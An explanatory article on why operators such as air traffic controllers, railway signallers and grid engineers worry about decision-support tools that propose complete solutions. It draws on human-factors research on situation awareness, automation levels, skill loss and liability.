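# Why operators worry about AI tools that propose solutions they did not make

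## What does it mean for an operator to be in or out of the loop?

Operators, such as air traffic controllers, train dispatchers and power grid engineers, are trained people who run a system in real time and are responsible for the result. Software has supported their work for decades, mostly by collecting data and raising alarms. Decision support tools help operators decide but leave the decision to them. Some of these tools now work out a complete solution, such as a new heading for an aircraft or a new order of trains through a junction. Such a solution is a proposal, which the operator may accept, change or reject. Air traffic papers usually call it an advisory.

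Many operators are hesitant about these tools, and their reasons are easiest to understand in light of some older ideas from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

### The control loop

An operator in direct control repeatedly observes the system, understands what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. They then see the result, which is the first observation of the next round. This is how operators catch their own mistakes early and learn how the system responds.

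Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same height, one flying north and the other east, on tracks that cross. Both are 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and flying at 480 knots, so they will reach it together in five minutes. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum spacing taught to new UK controllers as 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller sees the two aircraft on the radar, recognises that they will come too close, and decides to turn the eastbound one 20 degrees to the right so that it passes behind the other. She gives the instruction by radio and watches the aircraft turn. Ignoring wind and the time spent turning, the two aircraft now come no closer than about 9.8 nautical miles.

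Now suppose that, before the controller speaks, a tool proposes turning the northbound aircraft 20 degrees to the left so that it passes behind the other. The geometry mirrors that of her own plan, and the closest approach is the same 9.8 nautical miles. Carvell and colleagues describe a stricter standard, in which trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Both plans also meet this standard, because after either turn the aircraft pass and then draw steadily away from each other.

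The two solutions are equally safe, but the controller has already done the work for her own. When she planned to turn the eastbound aircraft, she checked the traffic to its south and thought about when to send it back on course. The tool's plan requires the same checks to the west of the northbound aircraft, and she has not made them. The tool has done the "decide" step. She still observes and understands, but now she does so to judge a plan rather than to form one.

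*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, by the NASA researcher Barshi (2024), describes a person as in the loop when she directly controls the machine, as an air traffic controller does when giving take-off and landing clearances at a busy airport. A person is out of the loop when she has no control or gets no feedback on what the automation is doing. Barshi's example is someone who sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed. A person in the position between these, which he calls "on the loop", supervises the automation and has to step in if it fails. Barshi considers this the hard position. If the coffee maker needed supervision all night, its owner would have to know which state it was in, which state should come next and what might prevent the change.

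A controller who receives proposals does not fit easily into this scheme. She gives every instruction herself, so by the test of control she is in the loop. But Barshi places airline dispatchers out of the loop when they receive flight plans that neural networks compute from winds, aircraft weight, crew hours, passenger connections and many other factors, because the calculation is mostly opaque to them. On his view, a person who makes the final decision is still out of the loop if they cannot follow how the plan was produced. Much of the debate over proposal tools is about how much of that understanding operators lose, and whether a better display could restore it.

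### Situation awareness

Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, describes three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, here the positions, heights, speeds and headings of the two aircraft. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean together, here that the two aircraft are in conflict. Projection is predicting what will happen next, including what will happen after one aircraft turns and whether it will then come into conflict with a third.

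Endsley distinguishes this state of knowledge from the process of acquiring it, which matters when a tool proposes solutions. A good screen can show the facts, and even the predicted conflict, whether or not a tool also suggests a solution. But a controller who searches for a turn that works has to look at the surrounding traffic, while one who reads a finished answer can skip that. Whether people then know less has to be tested in experiments.

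Critics of the concept of situation awareness mainly object that it invites circular explanations. Someone might say that a person responded badly because she had lost situation awareness, then cite the bad response as proof that she had lost it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately from performance, for instance by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking the operator where the aircraft are.

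A related term, the out-of-the-loop problem, refers to how people can become worse at detecting trouble and slower to take over when a machine has been doing their task. It can arise within minutes, when an operator stops following events, or over years, as skills fade.

### From warnings to automatic action

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Researchers commonly divide the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a great deal at one stage and nothing at another, so a single scale from "manual" to "automatic" doesn't show which stages are automated. A radar display with conflict prediction, for example, is highly automated in gathering and analysing information but leaves the controller to choose an action and carry it out.

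Four common designs differ mainly in the last two stages. With the crossing aircraft they would work like this:

| Design | What the tool does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Highlights the pair and the predicted closest approach | Finds a solution and gives the instruction |
| Options | Displays the turns of either aircraft that would keep them apart | Picks a turn and gives the instruction |
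| Single proposal | Displays one solution: turn the northbound aircraft 20 degrees left | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Action unless stopped | Sends the turn to the northbound aircraft after a countdown | Steps in before the countdown ends if the turn is wrong |

These categories overlap in practice. An options display that ranks the turns and highlights the best one comes close to making a single proposal, and a single proposal can approach automatic action if the operator is so busy that she accepts whatever appears. Still, the step from options to a single proposal is the important one here. Given a warning or a set of options, the controller in the example can still use the turn she had in mind. GridOptions, a tool for power grid engineers, likewise leaves the person to choose among several solutions. But if a tool proposes a single turn that differs from the controller's, she must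 either drop her own plan or find a reason to refuse the proposal.

### Bainbridge's argument

People worried about this kind of arrangement long before current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where engineers had automated what they knew how to automate. This left the operator largely with monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. She argued that automation removes the practice and knowledge that both jobs depend on.

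Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, and must then take over just when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual. The operator's knowledge of the process suffers too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build this knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

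An operator out of the loop also lacks current knowledge of the process, and this loss takes effect much faster. An operator in control carries in his head the results of earlier predictions and decisions, including what he means to do next, and relatively little raw data. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act on much less. In the crossing example, this knowledge includes the controller's intention to turn the eastbound aircraft and whatever she has planned around it.

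Bainbridge also thought that watching was harder than it appears. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help with that, but she saw a deeper difficulty in checking the computer's decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough for the job, so he has no clear standard for accepting or refusing them.

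Most of this concerns machines that act on their own, but Bainbridge also wrote briefly about computers that advise. Operators who follow advice, she wrote, react more slowly and less coherently than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in being "intelligent". She also cited a study that A. R. Ephrath presented in 1980, in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. She concluded that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a pace the person can keep up with, even where another method would be technically more efficient.

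The paper is a five-page argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its support ranges from established vigilance research to an anecdote about a plant whose operators switched to manual on the night shift unless management was present. The argument applies only partly to tools that propose solutions. A controller who must answer every proposal and give every instruction is kept busy, so the half-hour limit on attention doesn't apply well to her. The loss of practice is more worrying, because if the tool usually finds the solution first, she will get less practice at finding solutions, however many instructions she gives.

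### How common proposal tools are

In air traffic control, tools that propose how to keep individual aircraft apart are still mostly at the research stage. Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They wrote in January 2026 that operational tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do. They considered ARGOS, a prototype for the European agency EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht, the closest to an exception, but it was not yet in operation.

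EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* likewise describes Maastricht controllers' current aids as limited to detecting conflicts. MUAC's *ARGOS*, a set of 2023 slides from the Maastricht centre, sets out plans to go further, with support for deciding and acting in complex traffic and fully automated separation in simple traffic. The initial requirements widen the safety margin as predictions reach further ahead, from 5 nautical miles now to 8 nautical miles eight minutes ahead. If the centre carries out this plan, controllers will get help with decisions in complex traffic, where a solution is hardest to check.

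Other tools have been tested in simulators. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a three-day trial of a conflict-resolution tool with eight licensed controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. Project Bluebird has tested software agents that control simulated traffic by themselves. In January 2025 its agent Falcon completed three half-hour exercises without letting any aircraft come too close to each other. The assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory, because in several situations Falcon had not made sure that aircraft would stay apart. By August 2025 a second agent, Hawk, had earned satisfactory grades in controlling, planning and coordination, but not in safety. Falcon is an optimisation program and Hawk a set of hand-built rules, so these grades are weak evidence of what the strongest AI models of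 late 2026 could do.

AI proposals are already in daily use for planning further ahead. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART in the airspace around Washington, D.C., and on 10 November it announced that it was extending the system to all 22 of its en route control centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to individual facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore does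 not contradict the Project Bluebird account. A US controller with two aircraft on crossing tracks still works out the turn herself, although a recommendation may have influenced which aircraft reach her airspace and when.

According to Ryan, the FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights since its launch, fewer than four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first deployment until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after the launch, without addressing their questions about testing and training.

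## What do operators say worries them about proposed solutions?

Few operators have worked with a tool that proposes complete solutions, so most of their views on such tools come from experience with other automation. Railway signallers have worked for decades with automation that makes decisions and carries them out. Air traffic controllers have tools that warn them of conflicts. Power grid companies and drone teams have mainly contributed through workshops and design sessions. The worries they report fall into five groups: losing track of the overall situation, lacking time to understand a solution, receiving solutions that miss local knowledge, losing skill, and being held responsible for a plan they did not make.

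The evidence is limited. For *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) searched four databases and closely examined 25 papers published since 2015. Only 11 of these involved users in designing or assessing a tool. Two concerned railways and one air traffic control.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

The fullest field evidence comes from British signallers, who direct trains by setting the points and signals ahead of them. In many large signalling centres, automatic route setting (ARS) has done much of this work since the late 1980s. It uses the timetable to set a route for each train as it approaches and, where two trains need the same track, decides which goes first. It acts unless the signaller acts first, and it doesn't display its next move or count down to it. ARS therefore doesn't propose solutions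 for approval, but the signaller still has to judge whether its solution is good enough to let through.

A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks unsafe routes whether a person or ARS tries to set them. A bad decision by ARS therefore causes delay rather than a collision, so signallers can tolerate a machine they only partly trust.

For *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) interviewed eight working signallers and two former signallers with more than 80 years' experience between them. She also studied eight videos from 1999, averaging about three hours each, in which signallers at London's Liverpool Street centre explained their work to other researchers. Those researchers were not asking about ARS, so the signallers' remarks about it were unprompted.

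Most of the people Balfe interviewed liked ARS, with reservations. One preferred to work without it and another kept it as a backup, and both ran quieter areas. One signaller said ARS had to be switched off in a serious disruption: "It's got to go straight away". The man who kept it as a backup switched it off when trains ran late, when he could not tell what it would do with a particular group of trains, and on quiet weekends when watching it bored him. His account explains the habit well but does not show how common it is.

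Observation suggests that signallers seldom switch ARS off. In *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a researcher watched 21 signallers at four centres over 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, noting every five seconds what they were doing. Only one signaller worked without ARS. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening, and a typical intervention with the trackerball lasted eight seconds. However, 13 of the sessions ran entirely smoothly and only three included a major fault, so the study provides little evidence about the disruptions in which signallers say they switch ARS off.

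Much more often, signallers overrule one decision at a time. They often do this by placing an electronic "reminder" on a signal, which stops ARS from setting a route there. Reminders are meant to protect people working on the track and to mark blocked lines. One signaller told Balfe he feared colleagues were getting used to removing them just to let trains through. Signallers were weakening a safety device because they had no better way to restrain ARS.

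Balfe and colleagues also gave the signallers a questionnaire and compared the answers of the five who intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation, with those of the eight who intervened least. The frequent interveners reported less understanding of how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, and they trusted it less. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. The groups were small, and the study cannot show whether poor understanding leads people to intervene or the other way round. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity would produce about three significant differences by chance, but the researchers found nine.

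### Controllers and conflict warnings

*Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) reports work done for Project Bluebird. The researchers observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers, averaging an hour. The controllers' remarks are about conflict warnings, not proposed solutions.

One controller said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts. Another, who thought a tool was right 90% of the time, knew where to be careful with the rest. Controllers learn these limits by using the tools and swapping tips, and different shift teams use the same equipment differently. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect tool can be useful if controllers can recognise where it is weak. Their published findings are mostly what controllers told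 them and do not include a count of how often anyone ignored a warning.

It would be harder for a controller to learn the limits of a tool that proposes solutions than of one that gives warnings. She can check a warning by looking at the two aircraft, and she soon sees whether they would have come too close. But if she accepts a proposal and the aircraft stay apart, she does not find out whether her own plan would have been better, and if she rejects it, she does not find out whether it would have worked.

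Operators also remember earlier tools that fell short of what was promised. One signaller told Balfe he had come to his post expecting only to monitor ARS, but found that it "just wasn't capable of that". *The future of Air Traffic Management*, from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes controllers as regularly disappointed over recent decades by new tools that seldom live up to their promises.

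### Losing the picture

In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi write about the people who replan train services after a breakdown or a storm. They argue that when a machine takes over planning, operators without an active part feel "out of the loop" about both the state of the railway and what the machine is doing. They draw this from earlier research, not new interviews.

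The signallers knew where the trains were, but complained mostly that they didn't know what ARS would do with them. Predictability drew 53 comments from 12 people, more than any other theme in Balfe's interviews and recordings. A signaller can check what ARS plans for a train, but it recalculates every ten seconds, so the answer may be out of date by the time it sets the route. This matters because signallers have to spot trouble sooner with ARS than at a manual panel. At a manual panel, a train stops unless the signaller sets its route, whereas ARS lets it go unless the signaller prevents it.

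Signallers still kept watch over ARS. They generally said they would be happy to leave it alone for two to five minutes, about the time it takes to get a cup of tea. The longest absence Balfe and colleagues observed was just under three minutes.

The one signaller who praised ARS without reservation worked with the simplest version. His centre had lacked the money to program the rules for choosing between trains, so ARS just followed the timetable, and he found it very predictable. This is one person's view, but it fits the questionnaire results, in which signallers who left ARS alone differed from the rest in how well they understood it.

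A proposal tool would remove part of this problem, because the operator sees each action before it happens. She may still not know why the tool proposed it or what it will suggest next. Interviews cannot show whether she also becomes less aware of the traffic itself, since people are poor judges of what they have failed to notice.

### Too little time to understand

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, draws on a joint workshop with two power grid companies, two railways and Portugal's air traffic provider. It describes how these organisations see their problems and does not report interviews with individual operators.

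Grid engineers today find solutions largely by hand. If a line is overloaded, they might reroute power by changing connections, alter what power stations produce, limit consumption or draw on batteries, and they test each idea in a simulation. Mussi and colleagues describe a planned AI assistant that would recommend such actions. Every action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose a line will overheat and disconnect in 20 minutes, and a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, so the engineer has five minutes to decide. If she needs six minutes to understand the proposal, she cannot check it in time and can only accept it on trust or look for something that works faster.

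The closest thing to a proposal tool in Balfe's study was a set of ready-made contingency plans in ARS. Each plan would route all trains around a blocked stretch of track, and signallers could choose whether to use it. As far as Balfe could tell, none of the signallers had ever used one. Most did not know which plans existed, and they had no time to search through manuals while dealing with a blockage. The plans also fitted real events badly. One former signaller needed to keep certain trains away from a single broken junction, but the available plan would have closed the whole line. He wanted to build a plan to match the situation.

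These plans were fixed in advance, whereas a modern tool would compute one for the actual event. That plan should fit better, but the operator would still need to be able to change it. Golightly and Dadashi reach a similar conclusion about tools for railway disruption. An incident may last hours, and information and priorities change during it, so controllers need to adjust the plan's goals and limits repeatedly.

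Drone teams have a similar difficulty with supervision. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) draws on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant, but does not give the number of participants. In the prototype, an operator types or speaks a command, AI agents turn it into steps for the drones, and the operator previews and approves those steps before any drone moves. The agents therefore propose the solution, although the operator sets the goal.

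The practitioners wanted drones that could work without constant attention, but they also objected to "black-box" behaviour that nobody can explain, constrain or override. These wishes conflict, because every approval takes attention and a larger fleet may need more approvals. Merritt and colleagues suggest that operators set goals and limits for the whole group, and inspect or redirect individual drones when conditions change.

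### Missing local knowledge

Golightly and Dadashi warn that a planning tool may use only some of the cues a person would, leaving the operator to repair its solution. The signallers gave many examples involving ARS. If a train breaks down, ARS may keep giving it priority and hold other trains for it, without showing the signaller which train is causing the standstill. It has no information about faults on the track. It can also send a late, heavy freight train across the path of several expresses, forcing them all to brake, because its rules favour the more delayed train.

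Some of the missing knowledge is about goals. After engineers designed ARS, the railway introduced a performance measure that penalises trains for arriving five or more minutes late. Signallers began to take this threshold into account, but ARS kept following the old priorities. Changing its rules was slow and expensive, so signallers learned its quirks and worked around them.

Operators expect to supply the missing context themselves. In the railway plans that Mussi and colleagues describe, a person would check the AI's rescheduling options against information the system lacks. Operators can do this only if they can tell what the tool left out. Unless the display lists the facts the tool used, a plan that ignores a broken-down train looks the same on the screen as one that allows for it.

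Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* mentions signallers who complained that ARS does not do what they would have done. That might mean ARS missed something, or only that it solved the problem another way. The signallers Balfe interviewed all thought they regulated trains better than ARS did, but in her experiment, which covered normal and disrupted running, ARS reduced workload and improved performance. Signallers may be right about particular junctions and still underrate ARS overall.

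### Losing skill

Bainbridge's worry about fading skill hardly appears in the interviews. None of the themes Balfe identified concerns the loss of manual ability. Four signallers admitted that watching ARS could be boring, and several missed controlling trains directly, but they did not say they had become worse at it.

This may not be reassuring, because all the interviewees had at least five years' experience in centres with ARS, and many signallers of their generation had first worked in manual signal boxes. New signallers also had to learn each workstation without ARS before using ARS, and received no standard training in it. Bainbridge was concerned about the generation after the interviewees. People may also fail to notice a skill fading until they need it.

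Controllers' representatives are more worried. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) predicts that controllers will lose skill where tools take over managing conflicts without keeping controllers engaged in forming strategy and monitoring traffic. This is a forecast by a mostly European working group, not a finding about controllers who have used such tools.

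Operators who keep their manual skills may still be unable to work without the tool if their organisation comes to depend on it. Each workstation in Balfe's interviews had replaced two to five older signal boxes, because ARS let one person cover a larger area. One signaller thought that a single person probably could not cope at peak times without ARS. The same would happen in air traffic control if managers used a proposal tool to give each controller more aircraft than she could handle without it.

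### Answering for another's plan

In the example of the crossing aircraft, a controller who accepts the turn the tool proposes gives the instruction herself. If that turn sends the northbound aircraft towards a third one that the tool left out of its calculation, she may be held responsible, because she was the last person who could have stopped it.

The law on liability is unsettled. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) describes a legal framework that covers careless individuals, organisations and faulty designs, but does not address the problems that arise when people and automated systems act together. Responsibility could shift from operators towards the companies that make or supply the technology. A court would then ask whether the tool was defective, rather than whether the controller was negligent, as it would today. It may still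 be hard to say who is responsible for an algorithm that an outside vendor wrote and an air traffic provider introduced after vouching for its safety. IFATCA adds that blaming the programmers would change neither the outcome nor the controller's own sense of liability.

IFATCA holds that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. Its standing policy is that AI should support controllers' decisions and never replace them. The policy also calls for controllers' responsibility to fall in proportion to the level of automation and their ability to intervene.

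This policy is hard to apply to a proposal tool. The controller makes the final decision, so she would keep nearly all the responsibility if only the level of automation counted. Her ability to intervene is less certain, because although she can always press "reject", she may not have had time to understand the proposal or prepare another plan. How fair it is to hold her responsible therefore depends largely on how long she needed to understand the proposal and how much time she had.

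Refusing a proposal carries a risk too. IFATCA asks what liability a controller would face for declining to use a tool. If she rejects a proposal and her own plan goes wrong, there will be a record that she overruled the tool.

Rules about blame can affect signallers' decisions. When a train is late, the railway attributes the delay to whoever caused it. Most signallers told Balfe that they were responsible for running the trains, whatever ARS did. But one said, "It's better not to step in", because if he stopped a bad move by ARS, the delay would count against him. A signaller in the 1999 recordings reasoned similarly, and others complained about colleagues who did so. Balfe attributed this attitude to management and the delay rules more than to any difficulty in using ARS.

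The same could happen with proposals. If an employer blames the tool for accepted proposals and the operator for changed ones, she has a reason to accept a plan she doubts. Holding her fully responsible for every proposal she accepts gives her a reason to refuse any she cannot check, including good ones.

Much of the resentment comes from having responsibility without authority. In its 2026 report, IFATCA argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully responsible for opaque or poorly integrated automation when they have no influence over its design, testing or limits. It wants responsibility to follow actual control and knowledge, with designers, manufacturers, regulators and employers each taking a share. The 2025 paper criticizes how often controllers join a project only when a tool reaches the simulator or final validation, after others have already decided what the tool is for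 and whether anyone needs it.

*Artificial intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, calls for humans to keep both full control and full accountability. The International Federation of Airline Dispatchers Associations' *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* likewise defends dispatchers' judgement and accountability. The pilots' associations and IFATCA both reject responsibility without control, but the pilots' associations want to keep both, while IFATCA wants responsibility to shrink if control does. These positions come from bodies that represent the professions and have an interest in protecting their members' jobs and limiting their liability. They do not show how many individual operators agree.

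Merritt and colleagues report that adoption of drone systems depends partly on clear records of who authorised what. Such records would help investigators, but a bare list of approvals could leave an operator worse off, since it would prove only that she had said yes. To judge her fairly, an investigator would also need to know what the tool had shown her and how long she had to decide.

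## Do people lose track of a situation when a machine does the deciding?

Whether it is fair to hold a controller responsible for a proposal depends partly on whether she still knows what is happening in her airspace when she accepts it. Operators say they lose this knowledge when a machine plans for them. In simulator experiments testing this claim, people often cope worse when they have to take over from a more automated system. The evidence that they also understand the situation less well before they take over is weaker, and most of it comes from experiments on students.

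### Why awareness might fall

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes three roles that automation leaves to people. A supervisor watches a computer run a process and steps in when it goes wrong. A monitor waits for a critical event, such as a gauge moving out of range. A passive information processor has to understand what another controller, human or machine, is doing, and accept or reject it. An operator who receives proposals is close to a passive information processor.

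When a machine does the deciding, the operator may think less actively about the situation and so remember less of it. Psychologists have found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, a result called the generation effect. An air traffic controller who planned an aircraft's turn herself will probably remember the traffic she checked for it.

People may also monitor the situation less closely. Bainbridge worried about lapses of vigilance, and Kaber and Endsley also describe complacency, in which operators trust a reliable computer so much that they notice its failures late. Even a controller busy answering proposals could stop scanning the parts of the screen that the proposals don't involve.

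Automation can hide signs of trouble too. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, masking the growing problem until the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific. A proposal tool hides less than an autopilot, because the controller gives each instruction and sees the aircraft respond. But if the tool solves every conflict early, she may get little warning that her airspace is becoming hard to manage.

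Accepting a proposal can also leave an operator unaware of which options were rejected, a loss more specific to tools that propose solutions. A controller who decides for herself to turn the eastbound aircraft may have first considered a climb and rejected it because of another aircraft above. If the pilot then refuses the turn because of a storm, she already knows that a climb won't work. A controller who accepted the tool's plan has to search for an alternative from scratch, unless the display listed the rejected options. This fits Bainbridge's account of what operators in control keep in their heads, but the experiments described below did not test it directly.

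These explanations call for different remedies. A better display could restore missing feedback and perhaps show the rejected options, but it would help less with an operator who has stopped thinking the problem through.

### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known method of freezing a simulation to question the operator. Researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment and compare the operator's answers with its true state. In the example of the crossing aircraft, they might test perception by asking for the height of the northbound aircraft, comprehension by asking which aircraft are in conflict, and projection by asking whether the eastbound aircraft will come near any other after it turns.

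The method tests what people can recall with the screen blank, but at work they can look at the screen. A controller who has forgotten an aircraft's height but could find it on the screen in half a second would give a wrong answer, though she might manage the traffic well. This could bias a comparison between tools, because people who use a good display may have less reason to memorise what is on it.

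A few freezes can also miss a lapse that happens between them, and people who expect questions may pay extra attention to what the researchers tend to ask about. A larger problem for studying proposals is that SAGAT questions are usually about the state of the system, so a controller could answer all of them correctly and still not know what to do if the plan she accepted failed.

Other methods leave the simulation running. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes eye trackers that record where pilots look, and an experiment by Hainley and colleagues that used pilots' spoken reports of altitude, fuel and hazards on the ground. But a pilot can look at a fuel gauge, or read it aloud, without realizing that the fuel will run out too soon.

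In a study by Hainley and colleagues, thirteen people flew a simulated lunar lander that switched between automatic and manual modes. The more control loops they had to close by hand after a switch, the higher their workload and the lower their awareness. When they were busiest, they lost track of fuel, altitude and terrain. This result does not fit a simple version of the out-of-the-loop problem, because doing more of a task by hand helps awareness only if it leaves people enough attention for everything else.

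### The early experiments

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that decides by applying stored knowledge. They varied how much control people kept. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, rather than inattention or poor feedback. This supports the operators' concern quite directly, because the machine had replaced people's own thinking. However, awareness and decision time were only correlated, and something else about the automated conditions could have affected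 both.

Kaber and Endsley separated the parts of a decision more finely. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for any that reached the deadline. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers tested ten levels of automation, which varied whether the student, the computer or both generated options, chose one and carried it out.

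The students completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times and left them in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is a longer report of the same experiment, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

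The awareness results went against the concern that people lose track when a machine decides. Only comprehension differed significantly between levels of automation, and it was better when the computer made or shared the choice than when students chose alone or worked fully manually. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to workload, arguing that students who had to monitor, plan and choose had too little time left to look at the boxes.

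The level closest to a proposal tool was "blended decision making", in which the student and the computer both helped generate and choose options, and the computer carried out the result. Students understood the situation better at this level than at some others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the levels differed on questions about which boxes mattered most and how far the work had progressed. An air traffic controller also has to understand how each turn affects nearby aircraft.

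Students could also understand the situation well and still recover poorly when the computer failed. Recovery was worst at two levels of automation, both of which let students line up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Comprehension was poor at one, "batch processing", where the student made all the choices, but good at the other, "automated decision making", where the computer chose. Kaber and Endsley thought that working ahead had drawn the students' attention away from the present, so they reacted slowly when the computer stopped. A controller who understands the traffic well might be slow to take over for the same reason, if a tool has her thinking about conflicts ten minutes away.

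Giving operators regular spells of manual control may do less for their awareness than changing which decisions the computer makes. In Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people did a similar control task while also watching a gauge. The share of time the computer was in charge ranged from none to all. This share had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation. It mainly changed how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge.

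People seem to stay more alert when they make the final decision. In Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, 12 professional pilots flew with different amounts of automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. An operator who must approve each proposal also makes the final decision, so she may stay more alert than someone who only watches. But a fast response doesn't show that she understands the plan.

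### The trade-off across 18 studies

Experiments like these are small, and their findings conflict. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a 2014 meta-analysis that combined 18 of them. The researchers who did the meta-analysis expected more automation to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

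Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings instead. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a tool from least to most automated and then by their results, counting versions as tied unless their results differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs of versions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

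Suppose an experiment compares tools A, B and C, in rising order of automation, and people take over best after using A, next best after C and worst after B. Of the three pairs, takeover improves with more automation in one (B to C) and worsens in two (A to B and A to C), so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. If every step up in automation had made takeover worse, tau would be −1.

The meta-analysis averaged these values across experiments:

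| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages show how consistent the direction of an effect is, but not its size. An experiment in which people took control one second late counts as much as one in which they took control a minute late. The benefit during normal running is the most consistent result. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found clearly worse manual performance with more automation.

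The result for awareness is less certain. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change significantly in four and rose in two, both by Kaber and Endsley. The average effect was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the researchers who calculated it advised caution.

How the meta-analysis measured awareness adds to the doubt. Besides SAGAT scores and questionnaires, it counted errors such as following wrong advice without noticing the mistake. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of the concept complain about. A person can also follow bad advice while knowing the situation well, for example because she is short of time.

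The finding most relevant to proposal tools is that the harm begins when a tool chooses an action as well as gathering or analysing information. In six experiments that compared tools that only gathered or analysed information with tools that also chose an action, the average for performance in normal running rose to +0.68 and the average for manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware enough to take over. A tool that moves from warnings to single proposals also starts choosing the action.

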